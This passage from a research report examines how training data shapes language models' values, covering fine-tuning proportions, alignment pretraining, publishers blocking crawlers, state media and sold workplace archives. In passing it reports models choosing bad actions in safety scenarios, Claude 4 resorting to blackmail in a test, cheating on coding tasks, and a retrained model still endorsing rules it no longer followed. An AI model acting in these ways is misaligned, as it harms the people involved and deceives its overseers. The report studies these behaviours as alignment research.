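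This is strong evidence that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values, but weaker evidence about the effect of training data. Llama and Gemma differ in size, vocabulary and training recipe as well as in training data, and outsiders can't search either company's pretraining text for whatever caused the preference for "freedom".

A researcher can test the effect of training data more directly by keeping the base model the same and changing the examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using the Pew questions from OpinionQA. They kept the questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then wrote 25 rewordings of each training question and built eleven sets of examples, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained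 three base models on each set.

If a trained model sides with the Democratic majority on n₁ questions and the Republican majority on n₂, its agreement score is n₁/(n₁ + n₂). A model that matched the proportions in its data would score 0.7 after training on 70% Democratic answers. The models exaggerated whichever side had the majority, scoring above 0.7 in that case and below 0.3 when only 30% of the answers were Democratic. This happened with every combination of training methods, though the effect was weakest for the two that ended with reinforcement learning. It mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training examples hadn't covered, the models still moved towards the majority side, but by less.

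Only the proportions changed between runs, so the results are good causal evidence that opinions in fine-tuning data affect a model's answers, including answers on questions outside the data. They also mean that an outsider who learned the share of each opinion in a proprietary dataset could not infer the model's leaning directly from it. The order of training also matters. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models that already leaned one way on a balanced set, the lean disappeared. Balanced preference training with a common method (direct preference optimisation) barely changed it. These experiments used short multiple-choice answers that stated an opinion outright. A licensed archive or a set of support tickets would express opinions far less directly, and the experiments can't show how strongly those opinions would affect a model.

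### Pretraining with one ingredient changed

Fine-tuning a small model is cheap enough to repeat dozens of times. Pretraining costs far more, so few groups pretrain models just to study values, and those that do can rarely afford to repeat a run. They therefore need to know how much models trained on the same data differ by chance.

Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that another group had trained with the same recipe and data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training. The copies' overall scores on one stereotype test spanned 3.94 percentage points, but their scores on the part about physical appearance spanned 19.44.

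This range helps in interpreting their comparison of 25 data recipes, each used to train a one-billion-parameter model under the same settings. Removing Reddit from one training set brought gender stereotyping closer to neutral on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Models trained on only one of two web collections scored 61.0% and 61.9% for stereotyping, while a blend with three-quarters from the second scored 63.5%. The collections may interact in a way nobody could predict from their separate results, or the difference may be noise, since the ten Pythia copies had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on that same test and each recipe had only one run. A result for a single narrow category, such as physical appearance, is very weak evidence here.

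In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much science fiction and AI risk research about AI systems that behave badly. They trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

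The researchers trained the baseline model on the unaltered text. For the filtered model, they removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For the other two models, they kept all the text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training tokens. One model got stories, news articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and does the right thing, and the other got documents in which the AI does the wrong thing.

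The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
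|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is better evidence than the article column. Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents only from the article scenarios, with nearly 3,000 good and 3,000 bad documents for each one, so the models had effectively read about those situations already. On the textbook scenarios, the good documents worked almost as well, while the bad documents had no effect.

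The effect of the bad examples looks even weaker compared with random guessing. A model that picks at random between two options, shown in both orders, scores 50%. The baseline's 45% is not far from that, and the 51% after adding bad examples is almost exactly that. If the model had adopted the behaviour of the villains it read about, it should have scored well above 50%. Adding good examples clearly did teach a preference. The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between the two models with added documents, because both had the same amount of synthetic text, from the same writers, about the same kinds of situation. The main difference was what the AI in the documents chose to do. The model given good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 51% for the model given bad examples.

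The filtering result is harder to interpret because filtering removed neutral and admiring text about AI as well as negative text. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore can't be attributed solely to removing negative portrayals.

All four models then went through the same training as assistants, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the bad action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained earlier on bad examples now did better than the baseline, though still worse than the model with good examples, both with and without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly, and they cite research with a similar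 result for toxic text. They didn't test that explanation, and with only one run per model, the result could also be due to chance.

Adding good examples only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. When Tice and colleagues added them only during a short extra stage at the end, using less than a tenth as much synthetic text, the finished assistant chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were added throughout. Bad examples added late could also cause a lasting increase in bad actions, unlike those spread throughout pretraining. The effect of a proprietary source may therefore depend as much on when it was added as on its size.

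### Larger models and later training

A 6.9-billion-parameter model is much less capable than the systems people use, and people don't usually ask those systems to choose between two written options. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addresses both objections. OpenAI used the same synthetic documents to train two versions of a model roughly the size of o4-mini, each on about 340 million tokens of one kind of document, between pretraining and reasoning training. A third version skipped the documents. OpenAI left out its usual safety training, which could have hidden any effect.

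On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The good and bad documents led to similar scores on five of seven tests of chat behaviour. On the other two, the model with good documents was less likely to blackmail someone in a staged scenario, but the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. On the chat tests, models with either kind of document did as well as or better than the version without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about the subject might matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well.

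This seriously weakens the idea that a small share of well-chosen documents will reliably make a large model behave well. It doesn't refute the original finding, because OpenAI added the documents at one late point in training and never repeated the pretraining runs. Such a repeat may not happen soon. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group behind the original experiment says it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining lets it work with larger and more capable open models.

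Midtraining experiments can still isolate a cause, provided all training after the documents is identical. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which description of their intended character they had first been trained on. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to models of up to 110 billion parameters and used an invented world, so that the models could not have learned about it from the web. In this world, an AI clerk decides which crew gets each trading run. One model trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another trained on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one.

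When the charter and profit called for different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning examples, so the documents must have caused the difference. But replacing just 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut the first model's charter-following from 90% to 13%. In a related experiment with another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. That fits with OpenAI's finding that the effect tends to fade during later training. Most conditions had a single run here too, but chance is unlikely to explain the 77-point fall.

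A value from early training can also appear in situations that later training didn't cover. In one test scenario, Claude 4 used blackmail, and Anthropic considered three explanations: that its behavioural training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, that some other part of training had generalised badly, or that its safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Anthropic could decide between these explanations by examining its own data and training stages, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do.

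Talking to the model might not have helped either. After the 164 examples reversed its choices, the model Baines and colleagues had trained on the charter could still recite the rules, and it endorsed them in conversation about as often as before.

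## What changes when publishers close or license their text

In ordinary pretraining, publishers help decide which documents a model is trained on, whereas researchers made that decision in the experiments with charters and clerks. Publishers can leave their articles open, refuse the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies, or sell access. When publishers with different outlooks choose differently, they change the mix of viewpoints in the text left for training as well as the amount of text.

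Suppose 100 documents on the open web discuss a country's government. State officials scripted 20 of them, and independent publishers wrote the other 80. The independent publishers then close half of theirs to crawlers, while the state's documents stay open. The state now accounts for 20 of the 60 open documents, so its share has risen from 20% to 33% even though it added none. If a developer licenses 20 of the 40 closed documents, the state's share falls to 20 of 80, or 25%.

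| Situation (invented numbers) | State-scripted | Independent | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Half the independent documents closed | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 20 of those licensed back | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| The same 20 licensed and each used twice | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Half of all documents closed, the state's included | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The new share of state documents is s/(s + (1 − s)r), where s is the old share and r is the fraction of independent documents still open divided by the fraction of state documents still open. Closures change the share only if these two fractions differ; in the last row they are equal, so r is 1 and the share stays the same.

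Using the licensed documents twice restores the original balance, but half of the independent text then comes from 20 documents. If one newspaper group owns them all, its outlook counts for far more than before. The licence helps only the developer that paid for it, and a competitor without one stays at 33%. A model's answers could change by more or less than these shares do. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for example, exaggerated whichever opinion had the majority.

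### Who has closed their text

Most publishers that refuse crawlers do so through their site's robots.txt file. Each crawler has a name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, so a site can admit one and refuse another. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

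Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, tracked 14,000 web domains behind three open training sets from 2016 to April 2024. Sites that fully refused at least one major AI or archiving crawler supplied about 1% of the text in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, their share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. They expected the remaining text to shift from news and forums towards the websites of organisations and shops.

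Later counts disagree, largely because they sample different publishers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, studied news sites that a rating service considers reliable. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, published *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and FT Strategies, a consultancy, published *Robots.txt as strategic intent*. BuzzStream, a marketing-software company, sampled the top 50 news sites in the US and the top 50 in the UK, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* and Search Engine Journal.

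| Count | Sites | Refuse at least one AI crawler | Refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, May 2025 | 3,179 reputable news sites | 60% | 53% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets of all kinds | not given | 34% |
| IPTC | about 500 publishers | 49% | 38% |
| BuzzStream | top US and UK news sites | about 80% | 62% |
| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | 86% | 56% |

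The highest figures come from the samples of big publishers. The first row also doesn't show how refusals changed over time. Among reputable news sites, the share refusing GPTBot levelled off at about 53% in May 2024 and was the same a year later, while the share refusing ClaudeBot rose from 7% to 42%. Publishers that had already closed their text to OpenAI were probably starting to refuse other companies too.

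When a site refuses access to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, the refusal affects new visits, and Common Crawl keeps the pages it collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, came from sites that now refuse CCBot access to those pages. A developer that reuses old crawls therefore has many articles from before the refusals and mostly loses coverage of later events.

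### Whose text stays open

Both of the 2025 studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which judges outlets' accuracy and political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets with high accuracy refused GPTBot, compared with 4% of those with low accuracy. The share was 58% among neutral outlets, 20% among left-leaning ones and 4% among right-leaning ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60% of the reputable sites in their sample refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites.

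The difference between left and right depends on how researchers measure leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. On that measure, 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. Sites in the centre refuse crawlers more often than those at the edges on both measures, but only the other measure shows a large gap between left and right. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, sites with mixed and one-sided audiences refused CCBot at nearly the same low rate (2.6% and 3.0%).

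Individual publishers' crawler policies don't divide neatly by politics either. In BuzzStream's count, the *Daily Mail*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and *The New York Times* disallowed every crawler on the list, while Fox News, GB News, *The Independent* and Politico allowed them all.

Sites that disallow a crawler in robots.txt also may not actually block it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for blocking by requesting each site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About a quarter of both reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) blocked ClaudeBot, while 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites blocked Anthropic-AI. Judging by robots.txt alone therefore probably overstates how much more accessible misinformation sites are than reputable ones, at least for ClaudeBot.

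If publishers' closures are changing the training data, its mix of sources should shift over time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of text from strongly partisan sites in FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They also report much larger increases, of 44% to 55%, when comparing the years before and after 2023. The evidence that the share rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it rose, and they don't claim that publishers' refusals caused the increase.

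The share of news sites that block AI crawlers also varies by country. Fletcher (2024), in *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, looked at the most widely used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023 and found that 79% of those in the US blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. A newer count by Thunderbit (2026), a software company, found blocking by 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and 0% of Russian ones. That count covers 7,248 sites of every kind, so the number of news sites per country must be small.

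### State media in the open web

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide the closest real counterpart to the example with 100 documents in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. In the English crawls, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

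That increase came mostly from independent public broadcasters nearly vanishing from the web crawl, as government-controlled text barely grew as a share of it. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all pages to 0.013%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

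Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change in 2024 to publishers refusing crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. An earlier jump, in 2016, happened because controlled outlets more than doubled their pages. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 status to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled even in 2013. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

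The consequences are probably greatest in languages with little other text. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual set, and 58.5% of those come from government-controlled outlets, which is about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. In Khmer, state media supply 6.8% of pages, and 85.1% of those come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those come from independent broadcasters. If such a broadcaster closed its archive, a small language could lose much of its professionally edited text at once.

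### Who has sold access

Some licensing deals leave traces in robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed others, and attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. FT Strategies counted 30 commercial relationships involving AI or AI search, alongside 18 older kinds of deal with Google and Apple.

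The six newspapers come from only four countries (the US, the UK, Germany and France) and appear in three languages, though they are examples rather than a survey of the market. Licensing their text could help balance a model's English, German or French data, but it would add no text in languages such as Uyghur or Khmer.

The files also don't reliably show who has a deal. *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* are on BuzzStream's list of sites that block every crawler, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found them open to OpenAI. Either the newspapers changed their files or the two counts checked different things. A publisher can also block every crawler and send its archive directly to a licensee. And a deal may not cover training, since some of OpenAI's may include only the right to display a publisher's content.

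Whether text is open or closed also affects what a chatbot finds when it searches the web during a conversation. According to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the US foreign-policy think tank FDD, chatbots often send users to state media because those sites have no paywalls. When Li and colleagues gave four models retrieved state-media articles along with questions about disputed territories, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 set-ups and more often in 2. Testers studying the effect of training should therefore turn web search off.

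### Whether freely available text changes answers

The figures so far describe what is available to read. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated how such text affects a model. They focused on China, where they could identify news that the government had scripted or selected.

One study searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in either of two sources. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, and the second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. An overall percentage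 can therefore be much lower than the share on the subjects where a government cares most about the wording.

Waight and colleagues report that the 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own pages. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's original pages. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12.

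Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest of the text had spread elsewhere, which explains how state text can be more common here than in Li and colleagues' count, where state outlets' own sites supply just 0.2% of Chinese pages. A developer that dropped every state newspaper from its crawl would still have most of the copies. (Waight and colleagues also got commercial models to complete distinctive state phrases, which suggests that those models had trained on them.)

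To test for an effect, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled media (matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length), and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 documents and gave each one the same English assistant training. They then used GPT-4o to compare each checkpoint's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model, which had received only the assistant training.

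After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

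This is good evidence that scripted text can change a model's answers, and the comparison with other state-controlled news makes it unlikely that the subject matter alone was responsible. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight change in tone counts as much as a complete reversal. The effect was probably larger because the model was trained on the scripted articles last and had little earlier Chinese text to counterbalance them. Waight and colleagues point out that recent text tends to have more influence. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely any of this resembles commercial training.

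The experiment also did not vary the shares of text in a full pretraining mixture. It shows the effect of training a model on more state text, whereas the closures mostly reduce the amount of other text available for training.

### The same pattern in commercial models

Outsiders can't add articles to a commercial model's pretraining, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that state text had already influenced one. If state text has more influence in its own language, a model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other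 questions. The second figure is close to chance, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

Models acting as judges found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet (69%), GPT-3.5 (73%), GPT-4o (84%) and Claude Opus (88%). It also held for questions real people asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the country's main language. The lower a country's score for press freedom, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

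This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in many ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen, have much less text online, so models may write worse answers in them. The simplest alternative explanations are less likely, though, because the pattern disappeared when the questions were about the US or China instead of the speakers' own country, and it remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

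Other explanations are harder to rule out. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people writing in English, even without a government script. Developers may also train their models to handle political questions differently in different languages. Censorship is another possibility, since it removes critical articles before crawlers can collect them. In the example with 100 documents, removing the 40 documents has the same effect on the arithmetic whether a publisher or a censor does it. But if censorship is part of the explanation, the missing criticism would matter as much as the scripted articles, and the language comparisons can't separate the two.

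Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the question, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies' results together. The two main limits they name are that they could identify only some of the text that governments influence, and that they had no commercial model trained without such text for comparison. They also write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Governments write for their own citizens and for foreign readers, and the effect on models could be a by-product.

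The commercial models tested in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the team reran the tests on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The results are in *Model Audit*, part of the paper's companion website. All nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had only a small gap between the languages because its English answers were already strongly favourable, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is balanced.

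Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, reports a correlation across countries of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the newer models, which is very strong for data of this kind. But the rerun excluded every question that a model refused in either language, while the original included refusals. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the two models' results cover rather different sets of topics.

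### What a model loses without the closed text

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested whether a model trained only on open text would be noticeably worse. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One used all of FineWeb-Edu. Another used only pages from sites that did not refuse AI crawlers as of January 2025, a restriction that removed 8% of the text. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those had refused crawlers.

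Average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were effectively the same, at 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6. Removing the news sites did not lower scores even on questions about recent changes and political claims. But the second model was worse at resisting false statements designed to mislead it and at recalling facts from tables and lists. In a separate experiment that added closed text back late in training, medical pages improved scores on medical questions, while news made little consistent difference.

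This is partly because closing a website removes the publisher's own pages but leaves many of the copies, just as dropping state newspapers would leave most of the state text. Long passages that also appear on *The New York Times*'s website occurred in 0.354% of documents before the filtering and in 0.267% afterwards, often because other sites had republished the articles.

This is mildly reassuring about slant, because if so much news survives in copies, the balance of the training data changes less than the number of closed websites suggests. But Fan and colleagues measured knowledge, and two models that give the same factual answers can still favour different policies. A republished wire story may preserve the result of a vote but not the editorials about it. The filtering also reduced the share of news articles in the training set and increased the share of personal blogs, and none of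 the tests would show whether the model had picked up the bloggers' priorities.

Developers can apply the same restriction to a full-scale model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss open model whose developers checked which sites refused AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. English lost more text than the other languages, but it also has the most to spare, so its loss may matter less than one broadcaster blocking crawlers would in a small language.

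Licensed archives could correct some of these slants, since the outlets rated most accurate also close their text most often. But none of these studies isolates the effect of licensed news on a commercial model's values. A developer with a licence could test this by midtraining one copy of a model on the archive and another on the same amount of open news from the same dates and on the same subjects, then asking both the same political questions. The second copy would let the developer separate the effect of the licensed news from the effect of training on more news.

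## What workplace records and expert-made tasks may teach

Developers want workplace records because models increasingly do office work, and the open web has few complete examples of it. People at work write mostly for colleagues who already know the background and may control the writer's pay, whereas newspaper journalists write for strangers.

### The trade in office records

The biggest known sale involved Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, reported in August that Google would pay $10 million for about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and other business files. Even if the emails and Teams messages accounted for the whole price, Google would be paying less than two cents for each. The archive also includes 667,563 IT support tickets,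 about 30 million lines of code, board presentations and merger papers, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. Google says only that the data can help improve its products and AI models. Mercor, which Fortune (2026) describes as an AI recruiting company, was the runner-up with a bid of $7.5 million.

The flight attendants' union fought the sale in court. In October, more than 100 members of Congress warned both companies in a letter (Rep. Hoyle's office, 2026) that removing names might not be enough, because messages, crew base and employment history could together identify a worker. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after winning new protections, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Google agreed not to receive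 employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, or safety and disciplinary records, and promised not to try to re-identify anyone. Shepardson (2026) adds in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* that an independent agent chosen in consultation with unions will check the de-identified data.

The original contract let Google choose and pay the firm that removes the identities. It also required that firm to preserve "referential integrity", which means that each employee must keep the same invented identity across emails, support tickets and code changes. The Next Web points out that linking records this way makes the archive useful for training but also makes people easier to identify.

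Other sales are much smaller. When the captioning company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and task records, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, the start-up that helped her, claims to have processed nearly 100 deals for defunct companies in a year and recovered over $1 million for their founders, which averages little more than $10,000 a deal.

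Brokers also approach companies that are still in business. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation from November, which found brokers offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, documents, Slack messages and support tickets. The brokers also said that AI labs were spending more than $45 billion on private data. These are all sellers' figures, and a broker who wants a company's files has an obvious reason to quote a high price, though a working company probably has more to sell than a failed start-up.

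AI companies normally exempt business customers' chats from training, but this doesn't stop an employer from selling its own archive. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that a bill from Washington state lawmakers would prohibit such sales even if the data is de-identified.

### How an archive becomes a simulated workplace

A developer could add old emails to pretraining, where the model would learn to predict what an employee writes next. But much of the demand is for what Gizmodo calls "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where a model practises doing the job.

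Suppose a company's records show that a delivery arrived 20 boxes short. A task builder removes the names from the records but keeps the links between the order, the warehouse's message and the supplier's reply. The builder then picks a moment just after the delivery and loads everything written before it into working copies of the company's mailbox, chat program and stock system. The later records, which show how the company dealt with the problem, stay hidden.

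Next, someone writes the task ("sort out the shortfall on this order") and decides which files the model may read and change. These choices can make a task much harder. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes tasks in a simulated calendar. Models completed roughly 90% of the tasks that named the exact calendar to use, but only about 40% of those where they had to identify it from an ordinary description.

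The model then attempts the task many times from the same starting point. Each attempt is a series of actions, such as opening a message or editing a spreadsheet. As in other reinforcement learning, training then favours the attempts that the grader scores above average. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a test of 88 problems about buying companies, built on anonymised data from real deals. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed the problems, some of which take hundreds of steps, and a mixture of automatic checkers marks the answers.

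A grader can teach a model a norm that the grader's author never considered. Suppose the messages about the missing boxes also reveal that warehouse staff counted the delivery after clocking out, without pay. The grader gives 6 points for claiming the right refund and 4 for finishing without troubling the manager again. An attempt that raises the unpaid work with the manager loses those 4 points, so training could teach the model not to mention it.

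| Attempt (invented numbers) | Score | Compared with average | Score without the 4 points | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, silent about unpaid work | 10 | +5 | 6 | +3 |
| Right refund, raises unpaid work | 6 | +1 | 6 | +3 |
| Wrong refund, silent | 4 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong refund, raises unpaid work | 0 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

With the 4 points, the silent attempts average 2 points above the mean and the others average 2 below it, so training favours silence. Without them, silence makes no difference to the score. A grader that gives no points for raising an issue therefore doesn't necessarily train the model to ignore it, but it does when raising the issue worsens something the grader measures, such as time taken. For training to favour mentioning the unpaid work, the author would have to award more than 4 points for doing so.

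A developer could also judge a model against a company's past decisions. Le Fil IA's *OOAK reconstitue des situations de travail d'entreprises pour entraîner les agents IA des laboratoires* (2026) describes a start-up, OOAK, that rebuilds tasks such as restocking from the licensed records of companies with 50 to 500 employees. The AI lab can then compare the model's choices with what really happened. This need not affect the model's values if engineers only use the comparison to find mistakes. But if the comparison sets the reward, the model learns to do what the company did, even if that meant making small suppliers absorb every loss.

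### What office records might teach

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of ordinary office records on a model's values, so the following effects are hypotheses. A developer could test them with a matched comparison like the one for a news archive, by training one copy of a model on office records and another on the same amount of public text about the same kinds of business. Outsiders could try a small version with the about half a million emails that US regulators published from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Enron was not a typical employer, but the test would at least show whether an archive can shift a model's values.

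The first possible lesson is deference to managers. Employees may put their agreement in writing and save their objections for a phone call, or keep them to themselves, so an archive could make managers look right more often than they were. A tester could give both copies of the model a budget with an arithmetic error and an instruction to send it out, varying only whether the instruction came from a director or a trainee. If the archive taught deference, the copy trained on it would correct the director less often than the trainee, by a wider margin than the other copy. An arithmetic error makes a better test than a disputed strategy because a manager may have the authority to choose the strategy but can't change what the numbers add up to.

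A model might also learn to put the company's interests before the customer's, or the reverse, since sales staff write about keeping customers happy while finance staff write about limiting refunds. The Spirit records that Google bought leave out much of the customers' side. The Next Web's account of the contract lists 30.9 million call recordings, 15.8 million chat sessions, 2.5 million requests for disability assistance and the complaints to the US transport department among the excluded material. Excluding them protects passengers' privacy, but a model would then encounter angry or stranded passengers mostly through employees' descriptions. A tester could describe a cancelled flight for which the passenger is entitled to cash but the airline prefers to offer a voucher, ask for advice as the passenger, as the airline and as a neutral adviser, and count how often the answers for each role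 mention the cash. An airline's assistant may reasonably argue for the airline, so the answers for the neutral adviser are the most informative.

A more worrying possibility is that models learn to stay silent about wrongdoing. People who discover fraud may go to a lawyer, a hotline or a regulator rather than write to the whole office. The Spirit settlement also removes safety and disciplinary records. Members of Congress had asked for voluntary safety reports to be excluded because airline safety depends on employees trusting that system. That is a good reason, but the excluded records are also the most likely to show employees speaking up. Removing them could also have the opposite effect, by hiding cases in which an employer punished someone for complaining.

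A researcher could test for this silence by putting a falsified maintenance entry among the files for a routine scheduling task, and an innocent correction in a second version. A model with good judgement would mention the falsified entry but not the correction. If it didn't mention the falsified entry, the researcher could ask whether anything in the files looked wrong. A correct answer would suggest that the model could recognise the problem but didn't raise it, which calls for a different remedy than if it couldn't recognise the problem.

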